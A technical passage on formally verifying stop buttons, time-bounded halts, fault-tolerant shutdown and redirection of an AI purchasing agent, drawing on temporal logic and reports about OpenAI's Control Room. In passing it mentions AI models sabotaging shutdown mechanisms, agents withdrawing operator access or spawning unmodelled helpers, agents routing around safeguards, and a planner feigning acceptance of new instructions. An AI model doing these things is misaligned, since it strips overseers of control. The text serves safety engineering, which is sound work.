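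The proof has to cover a planner that is slow or stuck, even though most planners probably do read their messages. This can seem to treat the planner as an opponent, but it requires no assumption of hostility. The remedy takes little work, since a separate stop program can receive the operator's order and register it at once.

The logic allows the operator's strategy to depend on the complete state of the system, including things she cannot see. If a press worked only while the queue was unlocked, the verifier might find the strategy "press when the queue is unlocked", which an operator without access to the queue could not follow. Alur and colleagues also consider players with partial information, but show that checking formulas is then undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can do it for every case. For a stop button, it is simpler to require a strategy that needs no information,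 such as "press now". The engineer can then list who takes each step between that press and the state labelled *pressed*. If the AI system has to take one of them, the operator depends on its cooperation.

### Which results carry over to the real system

A proof about the model says something about the purchasing agent only if the two match. For formulas about all paths, the match has to meet three conditions:

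1. Every possible starting state of the real system has a counterpart among the model's initial states.
2. Counterparts agree on every label in the formula, such as *pressed* and *halted*.
3. If the real system can go from s to s′, and m is a counterpart of s, the model has an arrow from m to a counterpart of s′.

Computer scientists say that such a model simulates the system. Starting from condition 1 and applying condition 3 at each step, one can match any real path with a path in the model that has the same labels throughout. If a real path violated the property, the matching path in the model would violate it too, and the verifier would have found it. This argument works for every CTL formula that uses only A operators and applies "not" only to labels. AG(pressed → AF halted) qualifies, because "if pressed, then" means "not pressed, or". The formula for a lasting halt and the rule against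 early resets also qualify.

The model must include everything the real system can do, including nothing, though it may also contain extra behaviour. If a worker can freeze halfway through an order, the real path stays in one state forever, so the model needs an arrow from that state to itself. Fairness assumptions remove paths from the model, but every real path must still have a counterpart among those that remain.

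EF formulas can fail to carry over even when all three conditions hold. Take the button on a web page, where the planner can withdraw the operator's access. A modeller who leaves out access rights uses the single state R0 for two real situations, one with access and one without. R0 needs an arrow for the press because the operator can press the button in the first situation. Every real step has a counterpart and all labels agree, so AG(pressed → AF halted) carries over. AG EF pressed is also true in the model, but it fails in the real system because no press is possible in the second situation.

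To rule this out, the arrows on at least one route from each model state to *pressed* must be real. An arrow from m to m′ is real if, from every system state that m represents, the system can go to some state that m′ represents. Together with the three conditions above, this is enough for AG EF pressed. In versions A, B and C the route is a single arrow, so engineers must show that the press works in every situation that R0 or R1 represents. If every arrow in the model is real, the model and the system are called bisimilar, and every CTL formula carries over.

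For AG ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F pressed, the model may give the planner and worker moves that they lack in reality, but it must not give the operator one that she lacks. Alur and colleagues note a related advantage of their logic for systems built from parts. If a component a satisfies ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F p by itself, a larger system containing it does too, whereas EF p might not carry over. The component's strategy for reaching p already works against anything its surroundings do.

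### One program missing from the model

Suppose the planner in version C writes a small helper program that orders toner directly from a supplier, and nobody adds it to the model. When the operator presses the button, the stop mechanism ends the planner and the worker and clears the queue, but the helper keeps ordering. According to the model's variables, the system is in H, where *halted* is true. But delegated work is still running, so *halted* is actually false and condition 2 fails.

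A different helper would break condition 3 if it restarted the worker after the press. The real system would then go from the situation represented by H to the one represented by W1, but version C has no arrow from H to W1. In either case, the theorem about the model remains correct but no longer applies to the purchasing agent. Running the verifier again would not reveal the problem, because it checks only the model.

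AI agents make omissions like this more likely. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, contrasts them with conventional automation, whose rules for action can be analysed before it runs. An agent generates its course of action as it runs, using tools whose effects it may discover only by trying them. Engineers therefore have to verify the system that generates plans, because there is no finished plan to check beforehand.

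Existing methods often need the plan in advance. Of the 38 studies that Dantas and colleagues reviewed, 15 verify an agent's behaviour before it acts, and most of these require a finite workflow graph specified beforehand. Such a graph cannot include a helper that the planner creates at run time. Checking each action as it comes up avoids this problem, but cannot cover actions that the agent has not yet generated.

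One way to look for gaps in the model is to check that each step in a log of the real system corresponds to a transition in the model. If any step has no transition, the model doesn't match the system. Finding a transition for every step is weaker evidence that they do match, because the system may have behaviour that the model lacks but that hasn't occurred yet.

### Coarse models that include too much

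Defenders of formal proof can answer that a model only has to allow everything the real programs could do, without listing each program. Foster concedes that an agent's interfaces, permissions and computing resources limit what it can do, however inventive it is. A modeller can therefore replace the planner, the worker and all their helpers with a single component that may take any action those limits permit, in any order.

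For example, the company could run the whole agent in one Linux control group and route all orders through a gateway that the agent cannot modify. To stop the agent, a separate program closes the gateway, kills every process in the group and cancels pending orders. If the stop program runs and each of its steps works, AG(pressed → AF halted) holds however many helpers the planner has started. The model therefore needs no variable for the toner helper, and it supports a more general conclusion than version C with less detail.

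This is a good reply for formulas about all paths, and it is why Dalrymple and colleagues advise erring on the side of including too much. But someone still has to show, with evidence about the real system, that no process can leave the control group and no order can bypass the gateway. These claims are about conventional software with a fixed design, which engineers can inspect more easily than every program an agent might write.

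A coarse model can produce false alarms. If the agent has permission to submit jobs to a cloud provider, the model includes paths on which it submits them. The stop program doesn't reach those jobs, so the verifier reports a violation even if the real planner would never use the permission. The company can add detail to the model, extend the stop to the provider, or withdraw the permission. Withdrawing it is often the best choice, since removing a permission the agent doesn't need won't affect its work.

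For EF formulas, however, a coarse model can give the wrong result. Its extra behaviour can add a route to *pressed* that doesn't exist in the real system, as in the model without access rights. It can also add a state in which the operator has lost access, although the real planner can't take that access away. Checking AG EF pressed and AG ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F pressed therefore requires a second, more exact model. This model can be small because it has to cover only the button, the connection to the stop program and everyone who can change the operator's access.

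## Allowing for delay and faulty stop mechanisms

AG(pressed → AF halted) requires a halt but sets no deadline. If an operator presses the button at noon and the worker is still sending orders at midnight, the operator cannot show that the system has violated its specification, because it may still halt. The models so far also have no clock, and their stop mechanisms never fail.

### Why a log cannot refute "eventually"

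Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a property as a set of infinite sequences of states and define two kinds:

- A safety property forbids some bad event. Any execution that violates it has a finite opening stretch after which no continuation can satisfy the property.
- A liveness property requires some good event. Every finite stretch of execution, whatever it contains, has at least one continuation that satisfies the property.

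The rule against early resets is a safety property, because a single reset while the worker is running violates it. "Every press is followed by a halt" is a liveness property, because however many orders the log shows after the press, a halt could still follow and satisfy the property. *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (Boker, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) states that a finite observation can always falsify a safety property but can never falsify a liveness property.

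The verifier could refute `AF halted` for version A because it had the whole model and could find the loop between W1 and W0, whereas an operator has only the steps taken so far.

A lasting halt is no easier to check by watching the system. *A Lattice-Theoretic Characterization of Safety and Liveness* (Manolios and Trefler, 2003) lists "eventually always" among the liveness properties. Even if an operator in version B saw the supervisor restart the worker fifty times, that would not refute the claim that the worker eventually stays off, because the fiftieth restart might be the last.

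The distinction also affects what software can enforce. Manolios and Trefler cite an argument by Schneider that a program can enforce a security property only if it is a safety property. A gateway can refuse an order that would break a rule, but no program can step in just before a system breaks a requirement that something "eventually" happen, because that violation doesn't occur at any particular moment.

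### Adding a deadline

Alur, Courcoubetis and Dill, in *Model-Checking in Dense Real-Time*, extend CTL with time limits on its operators. In the resulting logic, timed CTL, the stop property becomes

AG(pressed → AF≤T halted)

which requires every path from a pressed state to reach a halt within T units of time. If T is 35 seconds and the worker is still running 36 seconds after the press, the log alone proves a violation.

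Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, explains that a response within a time limit T behaves much like a safety property, provided that time progresses. The condition matters because a carelessly built model can contain a path whose steps take half a second, a quarter, an eighth and so on. The total never reaches one second, so the system takes infinitely many steps without halting or reaching a one-second deadline. The modeller has to exclude such paths. In the real system, the equivalent precaution is to measure T with a clock that the agent cannot change.

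The formula for a lasting halt takes a deadline in the same way:

AG(pressed → AF≤T A[halted W reset])

Now a single restart after the deadline, without a reset, shows a violation. Version B would fail the first time an operator saw the supervisor restart the worker after time T.

Engineers can check such formulas with timed automata, which are finite-state models with clocks added. According to a handbook chapter by Bouyer, Ouaknine and Worrell (2018), engineers routinely apply timed automata to real-time control programs, and analyses of communication protocols have often revealed inconsistencies.

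Deadlines can also contradict other requirements. One rule might require the worker to finish recording any order it has begun, which takes ten seconds, while another requires it to be off five seconds after a press. Ouaknine and Worrell prove in *Safety Metric Temporal Logic is Fully Decidable* that an algorithm can always determine whether some behaviour satisfies a given formula in a timed logic that can express such limits. To detect this conflict, the engineers would have to write a formula that requires a press during recording, because a behaviour without one satisfies both rules trivially.

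### What the time limit covers

The delay between a problem and a complete halt has five parts.

| Stage | Begins when | Ends when | Counts towards T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The agent does something that warrants a stop | A person or a monitor notices | no |
| Decision | A person or a monitor notices | Someone orders a stop, and *pressed* becomes true | no |
| Transmission | Someone orders a stop | The stop mechanism receives the order | yes |
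| Cut-off | The stop mechanism receives the order | The planner can approve nothing more | yes |
| Draining | The planner can approve nothing more | No delegated work or pending commitments remain | yes |

Published figures often cover only one stage. OpenAI reports a maximum of 35 seconds for Control Room, its system for cutting research jobs off from model output. The definition that NDTV quotes covers only the cut-off stage, from when Control Room receives the instruction until the job can make no further progress. In OpenAI's short announcement, which Infostart's *35 másodperc alatt állíthatja le az elszabaduló AI-t az OpenAI új rendszere* (2026) reproduces, the time runs from "a decision to intervene", which would include transmission. The two measurements are nearly the same when the network works, but if the instruction gets lost on the way, the narrower one never starts.

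The cut-off takes time because the system caches recent authorisations to handle the volume of traffic. It reuses them for a while, so a job can continue on a stored permission after someone has stopped it. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero. Shortening the life of stored permissions increases traffic, since permissions that last 5 seconds need renewing seven times as often as those that last 35.

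Detecting a problem and deciding to stop the system can take far longer than the cut-off itself. CIOL reports that in OpenAI's September incident, the training run continued for about two and a half hours after the alert. A 35-second cut-off would have made up less than half a percent of that delay. Diario TI notes that OpenAI's announcement of Control Room does not specify how long a stop order takes to arrive once a monitor or a person has found a problem.

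These earlier stages need deadlines of their own. Under a rule that eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes, OpenAI halts a flagged process if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. In timed CTL, the decision part of such a rule is

AG(alert → AF≤30 min (dismissed ∨ pressed))

where ∨ means "or". Limits of this form add up along a chain. University of Kaiserslautern's *Bounded Response*, which describes the form as a reusable specification pattern, includes a theorem that it is transitive. If an alert always leads to a decision within 30 minutes, and a decision to stop always leads to a halt within 4 minutes, any alert that nobody dismisses leads to a halt within 34 minutes.

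### One hundred orders after the press

Suppose the purchasing agent's planner malfunctions and starts approving 2 orders a second. The worker sends one order every 2 seconds, so the queue grows by 1.5 orders a second. The operator presses the button 20 seconds after the malfunction began, when 30 orders are waiting. The stop mechanism takes 35 seconds to cut the planner off from model output. The worker keeps sending orders until the queue is empty and then exits. An order counts as complete once the worker has sent it.

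1. During the 35 seconds, the planner approves 2 × 35 = 70 more orders.
2. With the 30 already queued, the worker has 100 orders to send from the moment of the press.
3. At 2 seconds each, the last order leaves 200 seconds after the press.

The company could truthfully report that it cut off the AI model in 35 seconds, but by then the worker would have sent only 17 of the orders and would still go on to send the other 83.

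If the cut-off takes c seconds, the whole stop takes 2 × (30 + 2c) = 60 + 4c seconds, so shortening the cut-off by one second brings the halt forward by four. Even with an instant cut-off, the 30 queued orders would still take a minute to send.

The stop mechanism can instead act on the queue or the worker. If it ends the worker and clears the queue at 35 seconds, only the 17 orders that have already left are sent. If it also revokes the worker's credentials as soon as stop is pressed, and the suppliers check them on every order, none go through.

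| Stop | Orders sent after the press | Time until *halted* |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off the planner at 35 s and let the queue drain | 100 | 200 s |
| Cut off the planner instantly and let the queue drain | 30 | 60 s |
| Cut off the planner at 35 s, then end the worker and clear the queue | 17 | 35 s |
| The same, with the worker's credentials revoked at once | 0 | 35 s |

Revoking the credentials does not make the system halt sooner, because the planner keeps adding to the queue for 35 seconds and queued orders are pending commitments. Clearing the queue immediately would help little, because it would delete 30 orders but the planner would then approve another 70, which the worker would need 140 seconds to send. The stop mechanism has to end the approvals before it clears the queue, for the same reason that a controller should revoke the right to start tasks before listing them.

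The shrinking queue also lets us prove that the system halts. Manolios and Trefler note that proofs of liveness often depend on showing that a system cannot put off the desired outcome forever, while proofs of safety usually use induction, one transition at a time. After the cut-off, each order sent shortens the queue by one, and the queue cannot have fewer than zero orders. With 83 orders at 2 seconds each, the same argument gives a limit of 166 seconds, or slightly less if the worker is already partway through an order. The argument fails for version A, where the worker can add a standing order for every order it sends.

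If the operator spends 30 minutes deciding whether the alert is genuine before pressing stop, the worker sends 900 orders in that time and the queue grows by another 2,700. Improving the cut-off would make little difference to the number of orders sent before the operator presses stop.

### A limit on effects

A time limit by itself can permit a great deal of damage. A faster worker might send 10,000 orders in 35 seconds and still meet the deadline. The specification should therefore also limit what happens between the press and the halt. Let *sent* be the number of orders that have left since the press. The requirement is

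AG(pressed → sent ≤ k)

for some number k that the company chooses. To keep the model finite, the counter can stop at k + 1, since any higher number violates the limit equally. With k = 17, clearing the queue at 35 seconds is good enough. With k = 0, only immediate revocation passes, and in practice the press might catch an order halfway to the supplier, so a limit of 1 may be more realistic.

The number of orders can be a poor measure of the damage, since one order might be for a box of pens and another for 500 laptops. A limit on total value is often more useful. If no single order can exceed €1,000, then k = 17 caps the company's exposure at €17,000.

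The limit on effects is a safety property, so a gateway can enforce it. The gateway counts orders after someone presses the stop button and refuses any that would exceed k, even if the rest of the stop mechanism is late. A standing limit, such as 20 orders an hour, also applies before the button is pressed, so it covers the time spent detecting the problem and deciding to stop. It would have reduced the 900 orders in the half-hour review to 20, but it would also slow the agent on busy days.

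The gateway has to cover every route by which orders can leave, because the planner still gets model output for 35 seconds after the press and may respond to a refusal by trying something else. In a study described by Dantas and colleagues, safeguards stopped 94% of the unsafe actions by agents carrying out transactions with software tools. Yet in most settings the agents finished fewer than one task in twenty correctly and without a violation, because they found other unsafe routes. This is only one study, but it gives the company a reason to revoke the planner's access to suppliers at the same time as the worker's.

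Neither limit can replace the other. A worker that loses its credentials but runs forever meets the limit on effects and never halts.

### Faults in the stop mechanism

An actuator is a component that turns a command into an effect. The purchasing agent's actuators include the program that ends processes, the command that clears the queue and the service that revokes credentials. Each can fail in several ways.

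| Fault | Example | Change to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck | The stop program has frozen and never clears the queue | The actuator can stay in its current state forever |
| Slow | A revocation takes ten minutes to reach a supplier's servers | The step can take longer than its normal limit |
| Partial | A revocation reaches two of three suppliers | Each supplier gets its own variable |
| False success | An error leaves orders in the queue, but the stop program reports that it is empty | The report and the actual queue get separate variables |

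The label *halted* must depend on the actual queue. If it depended on the report, a system falsely reported as halted would count as halted by definition.

Each actuator also gets a fault variable, which starts as "working" and can change to any of the faults at any time, including after the press. If the number of faults were unlimited, the verifier would find a path on which every actuator is stuck, and every stop property would fail. The modeller therefore limits the number of faults on any path to m, and runs the verifier with m = 0, then 1, then 2. The result is a statement such as "the agent halts within 35 seconds of any press if at most one actuator fails".

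The limit on faults belongs in the model's transitions. Writing it in the formula, as AG((pressed ∧ faults ≤ 1) → AF≤T halted), gives a different requirement, because the number of faults is then checked only in the state where AF starts. The formula therefore also requires a halt on paths where more actuators fail later.

Checking one fault at a time can show that a backup is weaker than it looks. Suppose the stop mechanism kills the planner and the worker, and a separate gateway blocks all orders. If the gateway fails, killing the programs still stops the orders, but if the kill command fails, the gateway stops the orders while both programs keep running. The agent meets the limit on effects under either fault, but it doesn't reach *halted* when the kill command fails. To tolerate that fault, the company needs another way to end the programs, such as cutting the machine's power, and a way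 to clear the queue before the machine restarts.

False success is especially damaging when the backup waits for the main actuator to report a failure, because the backup then never acts. If the actuators are slow, their delays also add up. For example, if the backup starts after 35 seconds and takes another 35 to finish, the deadline has to be at least 70 seconds. Triggering both actuators at once avoids both problems, provided they don't interfere with each other.

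Limiting the number of faults makes sense for parts that break by accident, but not for parts the agent can reach, since an agent that disables one actuator may disable the next in the same way. Perez describes AI models that sabotaged their shutdown mechanism, so this concern is not just theoretical. The formal model should allow any actuator within the agent's reach to fail on any path, without counting those failures towards m.

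### Halting with a given probability

No company can guarantee that at most one actuator will ever fail. It can try to show that a failed stop is sufficiently rare. Probabilistic CTL, or PCTL, is one of the logics that Dantas and colleagues list for stating safety properties of agents. It replaces "on all paths" with a minimum probability, so that

P≥0.999[F≤T halted]

is true in a state if the paths from there that reach a halt within T have a total probability of at least 0.999. In its basic form the logic measures time in steps, so if each step of the model represents one second, a limit of 35 seconds is 35 steps.

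Simply putting this after AG(pressed → …) would not work. *Pressed* stays true after the press, so the requirement would also apply to a state in which every actuator has already failed. The probability of halting from there is zero, and the verifier would reject even a very reliable mechanism. The formula needs a label that is true only at the moment of the order:

AG(just pressed → P≥0.999[F≤T halted])

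After that moment, the model determines whether each actuator works. Arrows for actuator failures have probabilities, but the planner's choices stay nondeterministic, and the formula has to hold whatever the planner does. Assigning probabilities to the planner's choices would require knowing how it behaves during a malfunction.

Suppose the company has two stop channels, each able to halt the agent alone and each failing once in 100 presses. If the failures are independent, both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or once in 10,000 presses. The agent then halts with probability 0.9999, which meets the requirement.

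The channels may, however, share a power supply, a network connection, an expired certificate or a faulty software library. If 10% of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables both, the calculation changes:

1. The common cause strikes with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001.
2. Each channel fails for its own reasons with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, so both do so with probability 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081.
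3. Together, this makes about 0.0011.

Both channels now fail together about once in 925 presses, nearly eleven times as often as before, and the agent misses the 0.999 requirement. A third channel exposed to the same common cause would hardly help, because it would reduce the second term to less than one in a million but leave the 0.001 unchanged. Halving the share of common-cause failures to 5% would lower the total to about 0.0006, which meets the requirement.

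The channels should therefore differ as much as possible. One might be a program on the company's servers and the other a power switch operated by another team through a separate network. The planner must not have access to either, because one administrator account that controls both channels is also a common cause of failure. Control Room's central design has the same weakness, because although its few uniform code paths make it easier to check, a flaw in one of them could affect every job that uses it.

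The accuracy of the result depends on two input figures, the failure rate and the share of failures due to common causes. Engineers can estimate the first from repeated trials, but the second is harder to measure because joint failures are rare. A verifier does not check whether the share is realistic, and will compute a result from 0% or 10%.

### Fail-closed design

A system can treat some faults as stop orders so that they don't prevent a stop. In a fail-closed design, an action needs current permission to go ahead, so losing the permission service blocks it. Control Room works this way, and Diario TI reports that it does so whether an error or an attacker disables the service. When OpenAI announced Control Room in November 2026, this protection was active for all research jobs with frontier models and due to reach the remaining jobs within days.

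The purchasing company could apply the idea to its gateway. An order would go through only if the gateway had received a "continue" signal from the stop program in the last 5 seconds. The signal would stop arriving if the operator pressed the button, the stop program crashed, or somebody cut the cable between the program and the gateway. At one order every 2 seconds, at most 3 orders could leave before the gateway closed. A disconnected button, which made the earlier formulas vacuously true, would now interrupt purchasing, so somebody would notice.

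Fail-closed design blocks one kind of action and leaves everything else running. If Control Room goes down, a research job's own program can continue without model output. When the company's gateway closes, the planner and worker keep running, the queue keeps growing, and the bank still holds Friday's payment. The agent is not halted, and the worker may send the whole backlog when the signal returns unless somebody clears the queue first. An outage can also start new work if it trips a silence trigger such as the backup buyer.

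The outage may also affect supervision. CIOL reports that the monitors on OpenAI's frontier training jobs are AI models. A company with such a monitor has to decide whether the monitor should depend on the same permission service as the agent it watches. If it does, an outage stops the monitor while the agent's ordinary programs keep running.

Failing closed also does not protect against a wrong response. If the permission service is working but still lists a stopped job as authorised, the engines will keep serving it. The model therefore needs a separate false-permission fault, in which the service returns "yes" after a stop order. In a design that relies only on the service, this fault alone is enough to violate the deadline.

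## Specifying a change of course instead of a halt

On a modern train, the passenger alarm applies the brakes only if the train is standing at a platform. Between stations the train keeps going, and the driver decides whether to stop there or continue to the next platform, where passengers can get off safely. Perez also describes the order that grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in the United States in March 2019. It took effect immediately, but aircraft already in the air could fly on to their next planned landing. A specification that required the earliest possible halt would be wrong in both cases.

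A halt can also be the wrong goal because people depend on the service, or because the operator wants the agent to do something else. For example, a hospital that stops its purchasing agent still needs oxygen, and a company that changes suppliers may want its agent to keep ordering paper, but from the new supplier.

### Three ways to stop a machine

The machinery standard IEC 60204-1 defines three stop categories, which a manual from the motor manufacturer JVL summarises. Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* lists the same three under the American standard NFPA 79. The third column below applies them to the purchasing agent.

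| Category | Machine | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power removed at once | The stop mechanism kills the planner and the worker, perhaps halfway through an order |
| 1 | Controlled stop with power on, then power removed | The worker finishes and records its current order, the stop mechanism clears the queue, and both programs end |
| 2 | Controlled stop, power stays on | Both programs keep running and keep their credentials, but approve and send nothing |

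Category 0 depends on the fewest things working, but a heavy machine does not stop as soon as it loses power. Schneider Electric warns users to keep everyone out of the area while the machine coasts down. Category 2 gives the most control. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* explains that in this kind of stop, the robot stays on its planned trajectory and keeps its drive power afterwards. However, wenglor's *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from a sensor manufacturer, permits only categories 0 and 1 when there is danger and reserves category 2 for a change of operating mode.

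The same caution makes sense for agents. After a category 2 stop, a purchasing agent is paused but not *halted*. It still has everything it needs to send orders, so it stays paused only as long as whatever is holding it back keeps working.

### Reaching a safe state in the right order

Perez uses the term sequenced shutdown for the way a process plant stops. A refinery holds material that is hot, under pressure or still reacting, so simply cutting the power can cause a runaway reaction or a toxic release. Engineers therefore design the sequence in advance and back it with several layers of protection. Operators respond to alarms, an automatic system closes valves when a reading crosses a threshold, and relief valves and physical containment handle what the other layers miss. The automatic system must bring the plant to a defined safe state.

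IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1997), a draft of an international standard, defines a safe state as the state of the equipment "when safety is achieved". A note to this definition adds that equipment may pass through several intermediate safe states on the way to the final one, and that some states are safe only while something continuously controls the equipment. Los Alamos National Laboratory sets a stricter standard for a fail-safe design, which must reach a safe state and remain safe after losing its energy supply.

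A system that has halted can still need continuous control to stay safe. In July 2013 an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. Perez recounts that the engineer applied too few hand brakes to hold the train, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. That night, hours after the train had stopped, the locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut the engine down, as railway instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away, and the train rolled into the town, killing 47 people.

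A purchasing agent can have the same weakness. If a gateway blocks orders only while the stop program keeps telling it to, a crash of the stop program lets the orders through. Revoked credentials stay revoked without anyone's help. The label *safe* could therefore require that every sent order is on record and that the block on new orders would survive a power failure. The specification becomes

AG(pressed → AF A[(halted ∧ safe) W reset])

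The world model should include a possible loss of power in every state, so that the verifier checks whether *safe* survives it.

The order of the steps needs formulas of its own. If each step has a label that stays true once the step is complete, "step 1 before step 2" is simply

AG(step 2 done → step 1 done)

These are safety properties, so a program can enforce them by blocking any step that would begin too early. A sequence can also get stuck, so the system should be able to remain safely in each intermediate state.

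### Handing over a service

For a hospital's purchasing agent, the handover to the trusted replacement that Lu requires might go like this:

1. The stop mechanism starts a simple ordering program and gives it the record of open orders.
2. It checks that the program can place an order.
3. The gateway transfers the right to order from the agent to the new program, in one indivisible operation.
4. The stop mechanism ends the agent and its delegated work.

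The third step prevents a gap, in which nobody can order oxygen, and an overlap, in which both programs order the same oxygen. The requirement that the replacement take charge before the planner is switched off is written AG(planner off → replacement in charge).

The planner must not start or instruct the replacement. Otherwise, the replacement would be part of the agent's delegated work, and the system could not be *halted* while the replacement ran. For a similar reason, the replacement should not simply inherit the queue. Orders the agent approved remain the agent's pending commitments until somebody cancels them or they take effect.

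The continuity and stopping requirements can conflict. If the replacement fails to start, the company cannot switch the planner off without violating the formula above, and verification of `AF halted` will fail if the model includes this fault. The company has to decide in advance which requirement takes priority. An office can go without paper for a day, so it should stop the planner after a short wait even if no replacement has started. A hospital might instead have staff ready to order by telephone, and count them as a replacement.

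### Defining "redirected"

To specify a change of course, the modeller numbers the instructions in the order in which an authorised operator issues them. Let *newest* be the highest number so far. For each member x of the delegated work D, follows(x) is the number of the instruction that x is carrying out. For each commitment c, made(c) is the number of the instruction under which the system made it. Then

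redirected = (for every x in D, ended(x) or follows(x) = newest) and (for every commitment c made by a member of D, not pending(c), or made(c) = newest, or approved(c))

where approved(c) means that the operator has decided, since the newest instruction, that c may go ahead.

The formula has the same form as the one for a lasting halt. For every instruction number k,

AG(newest = k → AF A[redirected W newest > k])

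Once instruction k is the newest, every path must reach a state from which the system stays redirected unless a newer instruction arrives. A system fails this requirement if a supervisor keeps restarting the worker from a configuration file that predates the change, just as version B failed the test for a lasting halt.

Every halted state also counts as redirected, because all the work has ended and nothing is pending. A stop program that killed the agent at every change of instruction would therefore satisfy the formula. If the company wants purchasing to continue, it has to add a requirement such as AG(request → AF(answered ∨ pressed)), which means every request for supplies gets an answer unless somebody orders a stop.

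### Thirty orders for the old supplier

Suppose instruction 1 tells the purchasing agent to buy from supplier A, and the operator then issues instruction 2, to buy only from supplier B. The planner switches to B at once, but the worker still holds 30 orders for A, which it sends at one every 2 seconds, and its own supplier list is still the one from instruction 1.

The label "new instruction accepted" becomes true as soon as the system records instruction 2 and stays true whatever happens to the 30 orders, so it is as weak as *pressed*. A label meaning "the planner follows instruction 2" would be little better, since it is true even while all 30 orders go to A.

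Software for running programs on many machines already separates these stages. In Kubernetes, a widely used example, an engineer describes a desired state, and a controller changes the actual state to match it "at a controlled rate", according to Kubernetes' *Deployments*. The system numbers each version of the description. KubeDojo's tutorial *Deployments Deep Dive* explains that a second number shows the latest version the controller has processed, and that this number can lag behind the first. Even when the numbers match, the new programs may not be running yet, so engineers use a separate command to check that the update is complete.

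The company could deal with the 30 orders in three ways. The times assume that the worker receives its new supplier list immediately.

| Treatment of the 30 orders | Orders sent to A after the change | *redirected* becomes true |
|---|---|---|
| The worker sends them all | 30 | after 60 s |
| The worker pauses for 5 minutes while the operator approves 12 and cancels 18 | 12 | after 5 min |
| The stop mechanism cancels them all, and the planner reorders from B | 0 | at once |

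Sending every order to the wrong supplier satisfies the formula, because nothing from instruction 1 is pending afterwards. As with halting, the specification also needs a limit on effects. Let *late* be the number of unapproved orders from older instructions that have gone out since the change. The requirement AG(newest = 2 → late ≤ 0) rules out the first treatment and allows the other two.

If the planner reorders from B when the same order is already on its way to A, the company may pay twice. The planner should therefore wait until the cancellation is certain before reordering, which is another rule about the sequence of steps: AG(reordered(c) → cancelled(c)).

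### When a second redirection overtakes the first

Suppose the worker is sending all the old orders, and 20 seconds after the switch to B, the operator issues instruction 3, to buy only from supplier C. The worker has sent 10 orders to A and still holds 20. If the planner approved an order for B every 4 seconds, another 5 are waiting behind them, and all 25 are now out of date. The formula for k = 2 no longer requires anything, since a newer instruction exists, but the formula for k = 3 covers the remaining orders for both A and B. Any approval the operator gave under instruction 2 has also lapsed, because an exception that made sense when B was the new supplier may not make sense now.

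Messages can arrive in the wrong order. If instruction 3 arrives before instruction 2, a worker that obeys whichever message arrived last will switch to C and then back to B. The worker should instead ignore any instruction with a lower number than the one it is following.

This rule works only if each instruction is complete in itself. Suppose instruction 3 read "replace B with C". A worker that never applied instruction 2 would find no B on its list and keep buying from A. "Buy only from C" has the right effect whichever earlier instructions the worker missed. Kubernetes also avoids this problem by having engineers describe the state they want.

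An operator who changes course every 30 seconds, when each change takes 60 seconds to spread, exposes a gap in the formula. The system is never redirected, but each new instruction cancels the obligation to follow the last one, so the formula remains true. A further requirement closes the gap. Let gone(k) mean that no active part of the delegated work follows instruction k. Then

AG(newest > k → AF≤T AG gone(k))

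requires every outdated instruction to disappear for good within time T, however many newer ones arrive.

Another solution is to combine the changes. Kubernetes' *Update a Deployment Without Downtime* describes how an engineer can pause an update, make several changes and then apply them together. But this pauses only the update, and programs already running continue. If the company copied this method, the worker would keep sending orders to A until the changes were applied, so the company would have to pause the worker too.

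### Graduated intervention or a full halt

In May 2026, AI developers, government institutes, academics and civil society groups met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. The resulting consensus had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries and came with ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents. One of these, interruptibility, is that operators should be able to safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent should be unable to tamper with the controls for doing this.

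Under the guidance, developers should build the controls outside the agent's own reasoning and make it possible to redirect an agent without ending the whole job. They should also provide a range of interventions, from slowing or pausing the agent to isolating or ending it. The companies that deploy agents decide how serious a problem must be to warrant each intervention. Whoever controls the environment where the agent runs is responsible for reversing the agent's effects where necessary.

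IBM's AGENTSAFE framework, which the guidance gives as an example, has a "containment ladder" that starts by limiting how often an agent can use its tools, then isolates sensitive resources, and ends with a kill switch that allows no recovery. Google Cloud has proposed grouping an agent's actions so that an operator can undo each group as a unit, much like database sagas. These examples show that companies agree on the aim, but policies and designs do not show how reliably the interventions work.

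The main argument for graduated intervention is that it preserves useful work. Perez describes two American responses to automated driving, one a halt and the other a restriction. After a Cruise driverless taxi dragged a pedestrian, California suspended the company's permits for driverless operation. When the federal regulator recalled two million Teslas over their Autosteer feature, the remedy was a software update that added warnings and restrictions, and every car stayed on the road. For some systems, a partial restriction is the only realistic choice. A security control reproduced by Open Security Architecture has systems such as air traffic control enter a "safe mode" that allows only selected functions. An operator may also intervene earlier if the intervention is less disruptive than a full halt.

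A full halt is much easier to define and verify than a change of course. If each of 30 delegated tasks can be off or follow any of three instructions, there are more than a billion billion combinations, compared with about a billion when each task is simply on or off. Each level of intervention also needs its own label, formula and tests, and the software that carries it out is another possible target for attackers. Perez cites malware found in a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017 that could reprogram the controllers meant to bring the plant to a safe state.

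Evidence about a redirected agent is also harder to get. The operating system can show whether the planner is running, but not which instruction it is following. For the worker, follows(x) can be the version number of its supplier list. The planner, a language model, can acknowledge instruction 2 and carry on with its old plan. The modeller should therefore define follows(planner) by something outside the language model, such as a gateway that accepts only orders to B. This works for a change of supplier because a simple program can check it, but it would not work for an instruction such as "negotiate less aggressively".

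Approvals are another weak point because people can get used to confirmation prompts and stop reading them. The Singapore guidance reports that both Perplexity and Anthropic have identified this approval fatigue as a problem. An operator who has to review 30 leftover orders may approve them all, which would make *redirected* true without changing where any of the orders go.

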